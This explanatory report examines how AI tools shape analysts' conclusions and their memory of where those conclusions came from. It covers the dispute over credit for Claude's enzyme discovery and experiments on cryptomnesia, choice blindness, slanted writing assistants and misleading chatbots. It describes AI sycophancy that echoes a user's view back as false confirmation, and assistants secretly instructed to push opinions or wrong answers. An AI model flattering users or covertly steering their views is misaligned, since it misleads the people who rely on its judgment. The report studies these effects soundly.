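The measure describes how close something came to being decisive. It doesn't divide up credit, even though the two halves look like shares, because the two ones add up to 2. In an election decided by 11 votes to 0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote was decisive, so each voter's degree is one sixth, and the eleven degrees add up to nearly 2. If the vote is 6 to 5, each of the six voters in the majority has a degree of 1. The measure also depends on which causes someone includes in the model. If a colleague had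 independently convinced the analyst as well, the analyst, the tool and the colleague would each get one third, although the analyst and the tool had done nothing different.

### Hard cases

Sometimes the tool contributes only a question, such as "Whom was he on his way to meet?" The analyst searches hotel records, finds that a foreign officer was staying two streets from where the man stopped, and concludes that he was probably heading for a meeting. She produced that conclusion, and the hotel records are her basis for it. The tool's influence may still be large, since another question might have led her to a different explanation. The weight of advice can't measure that influence, because the tool never gave an estimate. The question also contains the assumption that he was going to meet somebody. If she never examined that assumption, part of her basis came from the tool.

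An analyst can also reject a suggestion but keep its vocabulary. Suppose the tool writes that the suspect "drove evasively to reach a meeting". The analyst sees no evidence of a meeting and leaves her estimate at 10 per cent, so the weight of advice is zero. But her report reads "We do not know why the subject drove evasively." The word "evasively" still implies a motive. That claim originated with the tool, and she endorsed it by signing the report. It may have no basis, since she never asked whether he was being evasive. One report can therefore contain both her conclusions and the tool's, so readers have to ask whose conclusion each claim is.

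A tool may also repeat an analyst's own hunch back to her. She types "Could he have been checking for a tail?" and the tool replies with two paragraphs on counter-surveillance. Someone who saw only the reply would think the idea came from the tool. She may treat the reply as a second opinion, but how far it should move her depends on how likely the tool was to disagree. Suppose, with invented figures, that a tool with no hint of her view would favour this explanation in 80 per cent of cases where it was true and 20 per cent where it was false. Its agreement should then raise her estimate from 30 to about 63 per cent. If the hint in her question makes the tool agree 90 per cent of the time whether or not she is right, its agreement is not evidence and she should stay at 30. Researchers call this tendency to agree with the user sycophancy. A rise from 30 to 60 would look the same in both cases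 to someone measuring influence, but she would have a good reason for it only in the first.

The analyst can improve on the tool's reasons, too. The tool suggests counter-surveillance, and its only reason is that spies often drive like this. She obtains three months of travel records and finds that the man drives this way only on Thursdays, before visiting the same park. The tool is the origin of her judgment and has had a large influence on it, because she wouldn't otherwise have asked for the records. Her basis is now the Thursday pattern, provided she would give up the judgment if the pattern turned out to be a clerical error.

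The analyst's name is on the report in all of these cases. It is often all the customer can see, and the customer can't work out the origin, the influence or the basis from it.

### The enzyme dispute

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced a discovery in biology. Its *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) credits Claude with having "autonomously discovered" the system, "with only high-level direction from our scientists". A few days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same system for four years and had shared their findings with Claude.

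The enzyme is a reverse transcriptase, which copies RNA into DNA. It occurs in jumbo phages, a group of viruses that infect bacteria. Its gene is next to a partner gene and a long row of evenly spaced DNA repeats. This layout resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Anthropic calls the combination "array-associated reverse transcriptases", or ART, and Mestre's group calls the enzymes "jumbotrons".

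*Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* (Goel, 2026) reports that Anthropic's team asked Claude to search public databases for interesting reverse transcriptases that nobody had characterised. *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026), citing Anthropic's preprint, reports that the agents worked for 21.5 hours without human input, in 949 sessions, and filed 19 reports for people to review. While reading the DNA beside an unusual enzyme, one agent wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye".

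Each part of the claim has a different origin. Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito* points out that a 2021 paper in the *Journal of Virology* had already described such an enzyme in a phage called MarsHill, along with a non-coding region next to it. Anthropic acknowledged that earlier studies had identified the enzyme. PJ Media's *An AI Went Looking Through DNA and Found Something Humans Had Missed* (2026) reproduces a passage in which the company claimed only that Claude appeared to be the first to notice the repeats and the partner protein.

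Mestre says his group had noticed these more than a year earlier but had not yet published. *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Irish Times, offers some support for his account. The Times reporters reviewed Slack messages, figures and other material documenting his research. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, told them that he and others had been talking with Mestre about these systems for years.

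This is good evidence that Mestre's group came first, but it doesn't show how Claude reached the idea. The philosopher Margaret Boden distinguished ideas that are new to whoever has them from ideas that nobody has had before, and Claude's could be new in the first sense. Anthropic's reply that it knew of no earlier *published* work is consistent with Mestre's account. Independent discoveries are common in science. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that a Stanford team had separately described a comparable but distinct system, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*.

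Measuring the influence of Mestre's work would require knowing what the agents would have found if he had never shared it. He had given Claude drafts of his dissertation and of a manuscript on the enzymes. He told elDiarioAR, in *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le robó sus ideas*, that Claude also had access to his laboratory's shared folders and his emails with collaborators. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts and that its molecular biology team could not see them. Mestre accepts that he can't prove otherwise. In an email to CNN, quoted in Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, he said a more plausible explanation was that "considerably more prior scientific knowledge and human direction" lay behind the search than Anthropic's wording suggested.

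Anthropic's scientists gave some direction by choosing the enzyme family and supplying five examples. According to The Irish Times, they did not describe their precise prompts. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas, noted that four of the preprint's six authors are senior molecular biologists. As with the question about whom the suspect was going to meet, a good starting point can strongly influence the result without containing the answer. If the five examples closely resembled the jumbo-phage enzymes, the search was much narrower than the number of sequences implies.

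In their preprint, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence for Claude's own contribution. In the session transcripts, Claude identified the system by reading its DNA and recognising the unusual repeats. They also attribute this behaviour to signals inside the model, Mythos 5, that respond to repeated DNA. Both make it more credible that the model could have noticed the repeats without help, but they don't rule out earlier exposure to Mestre's finding, because a transcript doesn't record what the model learned in training. If the model had learned of the finding but could also have spotted the repeats unaided, either would have been enough, so a comparison with what would have happened without that exposure would show no influence. Anthropic could run the same brief on a model trained before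 Mestre shared his drafts, but an older model might fail because it was less capable.

ElDiarioAR went too far in writing that the information could only have reached the model through Mestre's private material. A company he had advised applied for a patent in 2023 that covered the enzymes he had found. Patent offices normally publish applications after about 18 months, so the enzymes, if not the repeats, may have been public by 2025.

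The two sides share much of their evidence. Both analysed data from a 2022 experiment that recorded the viral RNA in a microbe infected by jumbo phages. Anthropic's scientists also found in the laboratory that the array produces a set of distinct short RNAs, but, as Constantin notes, they have not yet shown that the enzyme is active or works on those RNAs. The repeats are in the DNA regardless of who noticed them first. There is much less evidence for Amodei's suggestion that the system "could represent a new gene editing mechanism", and Mestre rejects even the comparison with CRISPR.

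Endorsement is easier to establish. The preprint's title credits AI agents with the discovery, but all six authors who put their names to it are people. Mestre's group had not yet published its own account.

An intelligence agency that trained a tool on its analysts' drafts could create a similar problem. The tool might offer an analyst an explanation that a colleague in another office had written months earlier. If she then found the colleague's report, she could easily mistake it for independent confirmation.

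## Why analysts cannot rely on memory to tell the difference

If nobody kept a record of where a conclusion came from, the analyst who signed it will usually have an answer, but she may be wrong even if she is sure. Psychologists have found that people often misremember the sources of their ideas, and that some ordinary ways of working with a draft make this mistake more likely.

### How people work out where an idea came from

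Source monitoring is the mental process by which people work out where a memory or idea came from. Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay set out the standard account in *Source Monitoring* (1993). In an encyclopedia entry with the same title, Johnson and Mitchell explain that a memory typically has no label stating its source. When people recall a memory, they infer its source by comparing its features, such as sights, sounds, place, time and what they were thinking, with what they expect of memories from different sources.

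Suppose an analyst remembers the idea that the suspect was checking for surveillance. If she also recalls a colleague's voice and the corridor where they stood, she will credit the colleague. If she recalls puzzling over the route and trying out other explanations, she will credit herself. Memories of imagined events usually have less detail of sight, time and place than memories of perceived ones, and more about the mental work of producing them. But the two kinds overlap, since some dreams are more vivid than some waking events.

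People usually make this comparison quickly and without noticing. Sometimes they check more slowly, by looking for other memories that would confirm or contradict the first. In Johnson and Mitchell's example, someone clearly remembers Frank talking to Paul at a party, then recalls that Frank was out of town. People tend to do this slower check when a mistake would have serious consequences. They make more errors if they were distracted when they first came across the idea, if they have to answer in a hurry, or if two sources produced similar material.

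The same process can make people confuse information with judgment. In a 1973 experiment that Johnson and Mitchell describe, people who heard that a man had dropped a delicate glass pitcher often remembered hearing that he had broken it. They had inferred that it broke while listening and later mistook the inference for part of the sentence. Similarly, an analyst who read that the suspect ran red lights might remember reading in the surveillance report that he was evasive, when that word came from a tool's summary or her own inference.

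A chat with a generative AI tool lacks many of the cues, such as a face, a voice and a room, that help an analyst remember that a suggestion came from a colleague. The tool's suggestions are text on the same screen as her notes, and one chat looks much like another. Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Memory Gap*, add that the suggestions fit the user's own context, that she can edit them immediately and that they increasingly appear inside the document she is writing. They also cite evidence that people can mistake easy-to-read text for their own, and language models write very readable text.

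The analyst can still go by how much effort she remembers making, but this can mislead her. She had to frame the request, read the answer and decide whether it was plausible, and her request may have contained half of the idea. A week later she may correctly remember thinking hard about counter-surveillance and conclude that the idea was hers.

### Claiming other people's ideas

Unconscious plagiarism, or cryptomnesia, is offering another person's idea as one's own without realising it. In the standard experiment, which Alan Brown and Dana Murphy devised in 1989, members of a group take turns suggesting answers to a problem. Later, each person tries to recall only their own answers, and then to think of answers that nobody has given. According to Plagiarism Today's *Is Cryptomnesia Real?* (2018), participants claimed other people's ideas in 3 to 9 per cent of cases.

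Those figures may include some knowing errors. Brown and Murphy required people to recall as many answers as they had originally given, so some may have filled the gaps with answers they doubted were theirs, as Hollins, Lange and colleagues (2016) point out in *Giving and stealing ideas in memory*. Later experimenters dropped the quota and still found unconscious plagiarism. The rate also depends on the task. In experiments reported in *Eliciting cryptomnesia* (1993), people took turns with a "computer partner" to find words in puzzles and plagiarised substantially more than Brown and Murphy's participants had.

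An analyst who uses a tool usually rewrites its suggestions, adds evidence and corrects errors, and this work can lead her to remember the ideas as her own. In *Elaboration inflation*, Stark and Perfect (2006) had people imagine some of a group's ideas, think of three improvements to others, and imagine others that another participant had already improved. A week later, people falsely claimed ideas as their own at high rates only when they had improved those ideas themselves. Imagining someone else's improved version did not have this effect, so the added detail alone was not the cause.

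Perfect and Stark (2012), in *Unconscious Plagiarism in Recall*, repeated the test with students who suggested unusual uses for a brick, a shoe, a paper clip and a button. A week later, the students listed the ideas they remembered as their own, with instructions not to guess. Each student listed an average of 0.26 ideas from other people that nobody had revisited, 0.5 that the student had pictured and about 1.4 that the student had improved. Students also remembered more of their own ideas after improving them, so the share of listed ideas that came from other people is a better measure than the count. These averages give a share of about 37 per cent for improved ideas and 16 per cent for ideas nobody had revisited. In a second experiment, on ways to improve the university and the city, the shares were about 41 and 27 per cent.

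Both experiments were small, with fewer than 30 students in each final sample, but they are consistent with several earlier results from the same laboratory. Improving ideas twice raised the number of false claims to as much as 13 times the usual level. Offering money for avoiding plagiarism did not remove the effect. Asking people directly about the source of each idea did not remove it either, according to a summary in *Plagiarism and unethical practices in literature*. In the 2012 experiments, it made no difference whether the students improved an idea for their own use or for an older person's, so editing for a customer would probably not protect an analyst.

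Perfect and Stark's explanation is that improving an idea takes the same kind of mental work as having one. The person later remembers the work and takes it as a sign that the idea was hers. Imagining an idea leaves a memory of a picture, which is easier to tell apart from the memory of having the idea. An analyst who takes a tool's paragraph on counter-surveillance, adds the travel records and changes "almost certainly" to "probably" has done much of this work. These edits improve the report, but they also make her more likely to remember the tool's idea as her own.

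People also mistake their own ideas for someone else's. Hollins and colleagues had pairs of people take turns producing ideas, then asked them to recall either their own or their partner's. People made errors in both tasks, but they more often listed their own ideas as their partner's. So an analyst might wrongly credit the tool with something she thought of herself. However, in an earlier study that Hollins and colleagues describe, people more often made the opposite error with ideas they had improved. This suggests that an analyst who has edited a tool's draft is more likely to claim the tool's ideas as her own than to credit the tool with hers.

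### The AI Memory Gap experiment

Zindulka and colleagues tested people's memory of work they had done with a chatbot. They recruited adults in the United States and Britain through an online platform, and 184 completed the experiment. Most used AI tools at least several times a week. In the first session, each participant gave five ideas for each of eight problems, such as how to reduce plastic waste in the oceans. Each idea was one to three keywords long. Participants then wrote a sentence explaining each of the 40 ideas.

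The software switched a chatbot on and off as participants worked, so that each person covered all four combinations of producing ideas with or without AI and writing sentences with or without AI. The chatbot ran on GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, and appeared beside the text boxes. When it was on, participants had to paste their answers from it and could edit them only by deleting words. When it was off, they could not paste anything.

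About six days later, participants saw their 40 sentences mixed with 20 they had never seen. For each sentence they recognised, they said whether they had come up with the idea alone or with AI support, did the same for the wording, and rated their confidence. Only 18 of the 184 had guessed beforehand that the second session would test their memory of their earlier work. The table gives the chance of a correct answer, as estimated by the researchers' statistical model.

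| Idea | Sentence | Correct about the idea | Correct about the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own | Own | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| With AI | Own | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Own | With AI | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| With AI | With AI | 79.3% | 89.2% |

Participants did worst on ideas from the chatbot that they had put into their own words. They identified the source correctly only 37.7 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from a coin toss. In the other cases, they said they had come up with the idea themselves. Zindulka and colleagues describe the drop from 92.4 per cent as a 95 per cent fall in the odds of a correct answer, because the odds fell from about 12 to 1 to about 0.6 to 1.

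Participants hardly noticed the difficulty. Their average confidence about the source of an idea was 85 out of 100 when they had done everything themselves and 80 when they had written up an idea from the chatbot. For those chatbot ideas, confidence did not predict accuracy, and the correlation was slightly negative. At the end, participants overestimated their overall accuracy by 12 per cent for ideas and 6 per cent for sentences.

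A second statistical model separated remembering from guessing. When participants recognised an item, they remembered the source of the idea in 39 per cent of cases and the source of the sentence in 62 per cent. Otherwise they guessed, answering "on my own" in 57 per cent of guesses about ideas and "with AI support" in 60 per cent of guesses about sentences. The bias in guesses about ideas matters for analysts because a report's ideas contain its judgment.

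Participants may have inferred some of their answers from the text. The second session displayed the sentences but not the original keywords, and 58 per cent of participants mentioned writing style as a clue. Someone who recognised her own prose could easily assume that the idea was hers too. This would produce correct answers when the idea and the sentence had the same source and wrong ones when they didn't, which is roughly the pattern in the table. Zindulka and colleagues reply that people score only 50 to 55 per cent when they try to identify AI-written text from style, so participants must have remembered something to do so well on the sentences. But this doesn't show how they judged the ideas. Even if participants did infer some answers, the result would still be relevant to an analyst, because she could make the same inference when rereading a report in her own words.

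The experiment also recorded whether a participant used the chatbot, not who had the idea. A participant could have typed in her own idea and pasted back the chatbot's version of it, and the correct answer would still have been "with AI support". Some of the 62.3 per cent may be cases like this. The experiment doesn't show that a chatbot causes more confusion than a colleague would, because nobody in it worked with a human partner.

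Asking the tool instead would not be safe if the analyst had only the tool's own recall to rely on. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a version of the source-monitoring test for language models. When the models had to keep track of items over a longer conversation, they correctly attributed 66 per cent of the items classed as perceived and 48 per cent of those classed as imagined.

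### Defending a choice one did not make

An analyst who can't remember where a conclusion came from may still be able to explain why she holds it. But people also give sincere-sounding reasons for choices they never made. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed participants pairs of faces and asked which was more attractive. In some trials the experimenter secretly handed participants the face they had rejected and asked them to explain the choice. Participants pointed out the swap in only 13 per cent of these trials, and in the rest they usually gave reasons for preferring the face they had turned down. The researchers called this choice blindness. Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, also found it in shoppers choosing jam and tea, who detected no more than a third of the swaps.

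The analyst could make a similar mistake with a draft. Suppose she writes "possibly checking for surveillance", and the tool changes "possibly" to "probably" while tidying the prose. If a reviewer asks why she chose the stronger word, she may mention the one-way street and the red lights and believe her own answer, although she never decided that they justified "probably".

The main objection to these experiments is that people may notice the swap and keep quiet. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments with 64 people in total and measured their pupils, which widen with surprise. Participants' pupils widened when they saw the wrong picture, whether or not they mentioned it, and they often failed to report swaps they had noticed. Johansson had earlier told the BPS Research Digest that interviews after the original experiment confirmed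 that people had not simply been afraid to speak up. Other studies suggest that timing matters. In *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions*, participants detected 18.9 per cent of the changes immediately but 60.9 per cent at some point.

Grassi and colleagues' results give good reason to doubt that 87 per cent of the original swaps went unnoticed, although a wider pupil doesn't prove that a person consciously knew about the swap, and some of their comparisons rested on very few people. But even if the analyst noticed the change to "probably" and found it awkward to admit that she hadn't chosen the word, her fluent defence of it would mislead the reviewer just as much about her basis for the judgment.

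### Reporting causes one did not observe

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued more broadly that people have little direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments, and often supply a plausible theory when asked for a cause. In one of their experiments, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None mentioned position, and nearly all denied that it had mattered.

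Nisbett and Wilson also drew on a 1931 experiment by Norman Maier that is closer to the analyst's situation. Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. The solution was to attach a weight to one cord and swing it. When people were stuck, Maier walked past and brushed a cord so that it swayed. Most then solved the problem quickly, but few mentioned the hint. When he also gave a useless hint, people credited that one instead. A tool's question or choice of word could likewise help an analyst without her realising it.

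Critics accepted many of the results but disputed the conclusion. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978 that Nisbett and Wilson often expected participants to report something they could not have observed. A person who takes part in only one condition of an experiment can't know how she would have behaved in another. Ben Newell and David Shanks argued much later that the shoppers may have been right about their reasons. Suppose they examined the stockings from left to right and preferred each new pair unless it seemed worse. Position would then have affected the order of comparison, but the shoppers would still have chosen the pair that seemed best.

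In 1980, Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that people can report fairly accurately what they are attending to while they work on a problem, or immediately afterwards, but that their reports become unreliable when someone asks them later to explain why they did something. On this view, an analyst could say accurately that she was comparing the suspect's route with his earlier trips, but her account of whether she would have thought of the comparison without the tool would be unreliable. Smith and Miller thought no participant could answer that kind of causal question.

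### How far the findings apply to analysts

None of these experiments tested trained intelligence analysts. The participants were mostly students or members of the public, who had little reason to care who first suggested an idea such as using a brick as a doorstop. Analysts work on one subject for years and are trained to ask where a claim came from. A few of Zindulka and colleagues' participants found sources easier to remember on topics they knew well. Higher stakes should also encourage the slower checking that Johnson and Mitchell describe. But cash rewards did not stop people from claiming ideas they had only improved, which suggests that motivation has limits.

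The tasks were also short, and writing one sentence about a three-word idea takes far less thought than weeks of work on an assessment. That extra thought might leave an analyst with more distinctive memories of how her view developed. But long projects also involve more rounds of editing and longer gaps before anyone asks about the source, and Perfect and Stark report that a longer delay strengthened the effect of improving an idea. An analyst might therefore do better or worse than the participants, so the experiments can't be used to estimate the profession's error rate.

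The most important difference is that analysts can keep notes. Zindulka and colleagues withheld chat histories to measure memory alone. In an office, a saved chat could show that the tool wrote "checking for surveillance" before the analyst did, but not what she was already thinking. To record that, she would need to write down her own view before opening the chat. If Ericsson and Simon are right, she is still in a good position to report it then.

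## How far suggestions move a judgment without being noticed

Nobody can observe the conclusion an analyst would have reached without a tool, so researchers compare groups. They randomly assign people to work with or without a tool, or with tools that favour different answers. They usually have to ask participants whether they noticed the tool influencing their judgment.

### Writing with a slanted assistant

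In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people in the United States to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote unaided. The rest had an assistant, running on OpenAI's GPT-3, that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. They could accept its words one at a time, ignore them or ask for others. For one group, hidden instructions made the assistant argue that social media is good for society, and for the other that it is bad.

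Independent judges then labelled the opinion in each sentence. People who wrote with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as those who wrote unaided to argue that social media is good, and those with the critical assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. The shift was about half a standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary. Participants' answers to a later survey shifted less, by about 0.2 standard deviations in each direction. In that survey, 45 per cent of those who had used the favourable assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35 per cent of the unaided group.

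Participants who wanted to finish quickly don't account for all of the shift in opinions. On average, people wrote 63 per cent of their sentences without accepting any suggested words, and took only 11.5 per cent entirely from the assistant. On a scale from −1 to 1, the opinions in the posts shifted by 0.38 among people who finished in under 160 seconds, and still shifted by 0.20 among those who spent four to six minutes.

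Few participants noticed the slant. When the assistant's suggestions matched their opinion, only 10 per cent thought the suggestions unbalanced. When the suggestions contradicted their opinion, 30 per cent did, but more than half still called them balanced and reasonable. In the first group, 34 per cent thought the assistant had inspired or changed their thinking and argument, compared with about 20 per cent in the second. The first group had also accepted more suggestions, so they may have judged the assistant's influence by how much of its text they used, which is a poor guide to how much their opinions had changed.

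Most of the people who denied being influenced may have been right about their opinions, because a rise from 35 to 45 per cent could mean that the assistant changed the survey answers of only one person in ten. Their denials are less convincing for the posts, where the effect was larger. The researchers also deliberately made the slant strong and chose a topic on which they expected few people to have entrenched views. An analyst who has followed one country for ten years would probably be harder to sway.

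Jakesch and colleagues doubt that participants were simply persuaded by good arguments. If they had been, their opinions should have shifted gradually as they read more suggestions, but the posts already differed in the first sentence. People may instead have inferred their opinions from what they had written. An analyst could do the same if a tool suggested the word "evasively" while she was describing how the suspect drove. She might accept the word to finish the sentence and later take the sentence as a record of what she thought.

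### Warnings that didn't help

Several of the same researchers later tested more contentious subjects. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) reported two preregistered experiments (their plans were published in advance) with 2,582 people in total. *Science Advances* published it in March 2026 as *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*. The issues included standardised testing in schools, the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Participants' attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position, and most participants were unaware of it.

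Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* reports that biased suggestions shifted opinions by roughly half a point on a scale from 1 to 5, even among people who didn't accept the suggested text. The figure comes from a news aggregator's summary, so the size of the shift is less certain than its direction.

The researchers also told some participants about the assistant's bias, either before or after they wrote. Neither the warning nor the debriefing made a difference. Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* reports that this surprised Williams-Ceci, because warnings and debriefings had protected people in earlier research on misinformation. Telling analysts that a tool leans one way may therefore do little to correct its influence on them, at least when it makes suggestions as they write.

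Suggestions also moved opinions more than ready-made arguments did. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* attributes this to users in effect writing the biased views themselves, which psychologists know can change a person's attitudes. This fits the memory experiments in which people later claimed ideas they had worked to improve. But it can't be the whole explanation if people who accepted none of the suggested text also changed their opinions. They may have changed what they wrote in response to suggestions they rejected, or the suggestions may have drawn their attention to one side of the question.

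### Consultants and a misleading case

Opinions about social media have no correct answer, so these experiments can't show whether a tool made anyone's judgment worse. Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, tested this with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Some worked alone, some had GPT-4 (then OpenAI's most capable model), and some had GPT-4 and a short training session on how to use it.

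GPT-4 was well suited to one set of tasks, on developing and marketing a new shoe. Consultants who used it completed 12 per cent more of these tasks, worked about 25 per cent faster and received much higher marks for quality. In another task, a business case, consultants had to recommend which of a company's brands to invest in. The researchers designed it so that the spreadsheet alone suggested a plausible but wrong answer, and consultants needed details from the interview notes to find the right one. About 84 per cent of the consultants working alone recommended the right brand, compared with 70 per cent of those with GPT-4 and 60 per cent of those who had both GPT-4 and the training.

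This case is closer to an analyst's work than writing a post about social media is, since the consultants had to combine numbers with what people had said and defend a conclusion. Graders also gave higher marks to recommendations written with GPT-4, even when they were wrong, so a reader who judged the work by its prose would have been misled. But the main measure, whether the answer was correct, doesn't show how many consultants first reached the right answer and then abandoned it, or whether those who were wrong thought of the answer as their own.

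GPT-4 is long out of date, and a current model might solve that case. The experiment's more lasting result is that skilled professionals couldn't reliably tell which of two reasonable-looking tasks the tool would get wrong.

### Adopting a wrong answer

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, controlled whether the AI tool was right. They gave people seven short puzzles that invite a quick but wrong answer. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but most people think of ten. Participants could consult a chatbot running on GPT-4o beside each puzzle. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one to others, with a short explanation either way.

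The first of three experiments involved 359 people. The 121 without a chatbot solved 45.8 per cent of the puzzles. Those with a chatbot solved 71.0 per cent when it was set to be right and 31.5 per cent when it was set to be wrong. They consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles, and when it gave them a wrong answer, they followed it 79.8 per cent of the time.

Shaw and Nave call this cognitive surrender, which they define as adopting a tool's answer with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which a person hands part of a task to a tool, such as a calculator, but keeps thinking about the task.

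The figure of 79.8 per cent overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have given the same wrong answers without it. Access to a misleading chatbot lowered accuracy by 14.3 percentage points, and people consulted it on 52.8 per cent of those puzzles. If access made no difference on the rest, accuracy fell by about 27 points on the puzzles where people consulted it (14.3 / 0.528). In 100 consultations, people would therefore adopt the chatbot's wrong answer about 80 times, but it would cause only about 27 extra errors. They would probably have made most of the other errors alone.

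Participants with a chatbot rated their confidence at 77 out of 100 on average, compared with 65 for those without one, although the chatbot was wrong about half the time. Chatbot users' confidence didn't reliably fall when they happened to receive more wrong answers.

One of the other two experiments limited people to 30 seconds per puzzle. This made them less accurate, but they followed wrong answers about as often as people with no limit, 72 per cent of the time compared with 75. In the third experiment, some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned at once whether they had been right. They rejected 42 per cent of the wrong answers they consulted, compared with 20 per cent in the control group. They also followed correct answers slightly more often, so they had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious.

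Shaw and Nave gave the rewards and the feedback together, so the result doesn't show which mattered. The difference is important for analysts, who have good reasons to want to be right but may not learn for years, if ever, whether they were.

Part of Shaw and Nave's definition of surrender also goes beyond what they measured. They write that people who surrender accept the tool's answer as their own, but they never asked participants whether they saw the answer that way. They counted a trial as surrender whenever someone consulted the chatbot and gave its wrong answer, which would include a person who checked the reasoning carefully and missed the error. Wharton Executive Education (2026) presents the work as evidence for a third mode of human cognition, as influential today as intuition and deliberation. Seven puzzles are a narrow basis for such a broad claim, though they show that people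 readily adopt wrong answers from a tool and that using it makes them more confident.

### Financial analysts with a new tool

The closest evidence on working analysts comes from investment research. *Generative AI for Analysts* (Xue, Zhang and Zhu, 2026), a working paper first circulated in 2025, examines what happened after FactSet, a financial data company, introduced a generative AI tool called Mercury in December 2023. Mercury uses FactSet's databases to answer questions in ordinary language, draws charts and helps assemble presentations.

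The researchers collected reports that American equity analysts had written between January 2022 and October 2024. Their main sample has 46,853 observations, each pairing a report with a company it covers, from 413 teams of analysts at 21 brokerages. They compared reports that cited FactSet with reports that didn't, before and after Mercury's launch. A larger change in the FactSet reports would suggest that Mercury was responsible, while an equal change in both kinds would probably have a more general cause, such as the spread of ChatGPT.

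The FactSet reports became richer, with 26 per cent more distinct sources, 24 per cent more topics and 21 per cent more analytical methods. Analysts were also somewhat more likely to publish them within three days of a company's results. But their earnings forecasts became 0.157 standard deviations less accurate relative to other analysts' recent forecasts for the same company.

The loss was concentrated among busy analysts. The table gives the change in relative accuracy, in standard deviations, under heavier and lighter workloads.

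| Measure of workload | Heavier | Lighter |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered (more or fewer) | −0.174 | +0.044 |
| Size of the analyst's team (smaller or larger) | −0.191 | −0.020 |
| Companies with forecasts revised that day (several or one) | −0.205 | −0.066 |

All three losses under heavier workloads are statistically significant, and none of the changes under lighter workloads is. The difference between heavier and lighter workloads is reasonably well supported for the number of companies covered but less so for the other two measures.

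Xue and colleagues think the tool gave analysts more material than they had time to check and reconcile. After the launch, the FactSet reports contained more conflicting signals about whether earnings would rise or fall, and reports with more conflict had less accurate forecasts. The researchers also trained a statistical model to forecast earnings from the signals in the reports, company accounts and other analysts' forecasts. The model's accuracy did not fall after the launch, even for the busy analysts' reports. The information was apparently still useful, but the analysts used it less well. The test is imperfect because the model's training data included later years than some of those it was forecasting.

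Mercury may have affected analysts' forecasts by changing the information in front of them, much as a tool's question can lead an analyst to check hotel records. This influence probably differs from that of a slanted assistant or a chatbot that gives wrong answers, since nothing in the results suggests that analysts copied a bad conclusion from Mercury. An analyst could truthfully report that she had reached every conclusion herself, even if her forecast was worse than it would have been without the tool.

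Xue and colleagues could see whether a report cited FactSet, but not whether the analysts who wrote it had used Mercury. They note that FactSet's AI preview programme had grown to just over 50 clients by the end of its 2024 financial year, so some of the reports they treat as exposed to the tool may have been written without it. They think this makes their estimates too low, since unexposed reports would dilute any effect. But analysts chose whether to cite FactSet, and the share of reports that did rose from about a quarter to nearly half, so some of the difference may come from which analysts started citing it and for which companies. The researchers found no similar changes in reports that cited rival data companies, which makes an industry-wide trend an unlikely explanation. They didn't ask analysts how much they thought the tool had affected their forecasts.

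A 2025 study of Italy's one-month ban on ChatGPT indicated that access to the tool had improved Italian financial analysts' forecasts. Xue and colleagues, who contrast this with their own result, suggest that a general chatbot saves time on routine work such as summarising, while a tool attached to a large database adds to what an analyst has to read. If they are right, the effect of the CIA's planned AI "coworkers" could depend on how much the agency reduces its analysts' other work.

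### When the tool returns the analyst's own view

Influence can also run from the analyst to the tool. A sycophantic tool picks up her opinion from how she words her question and restates it in better prose. She may then tell a reviewer that she checked her view against the tool's.

While building their assistant, Jakesch and colleagues put a hidden instruction at the start of each post to set which side the model would take. When a writer argued strongly for the other side, the model's suggestions shifted to match the writer's view. The researchers had to repeat the instruction just before the writer's latest sentence to keep the assistant on its assigned side. An analyst's ordinary tool has no such instruction to keep its suggestions from following the analyst's view.

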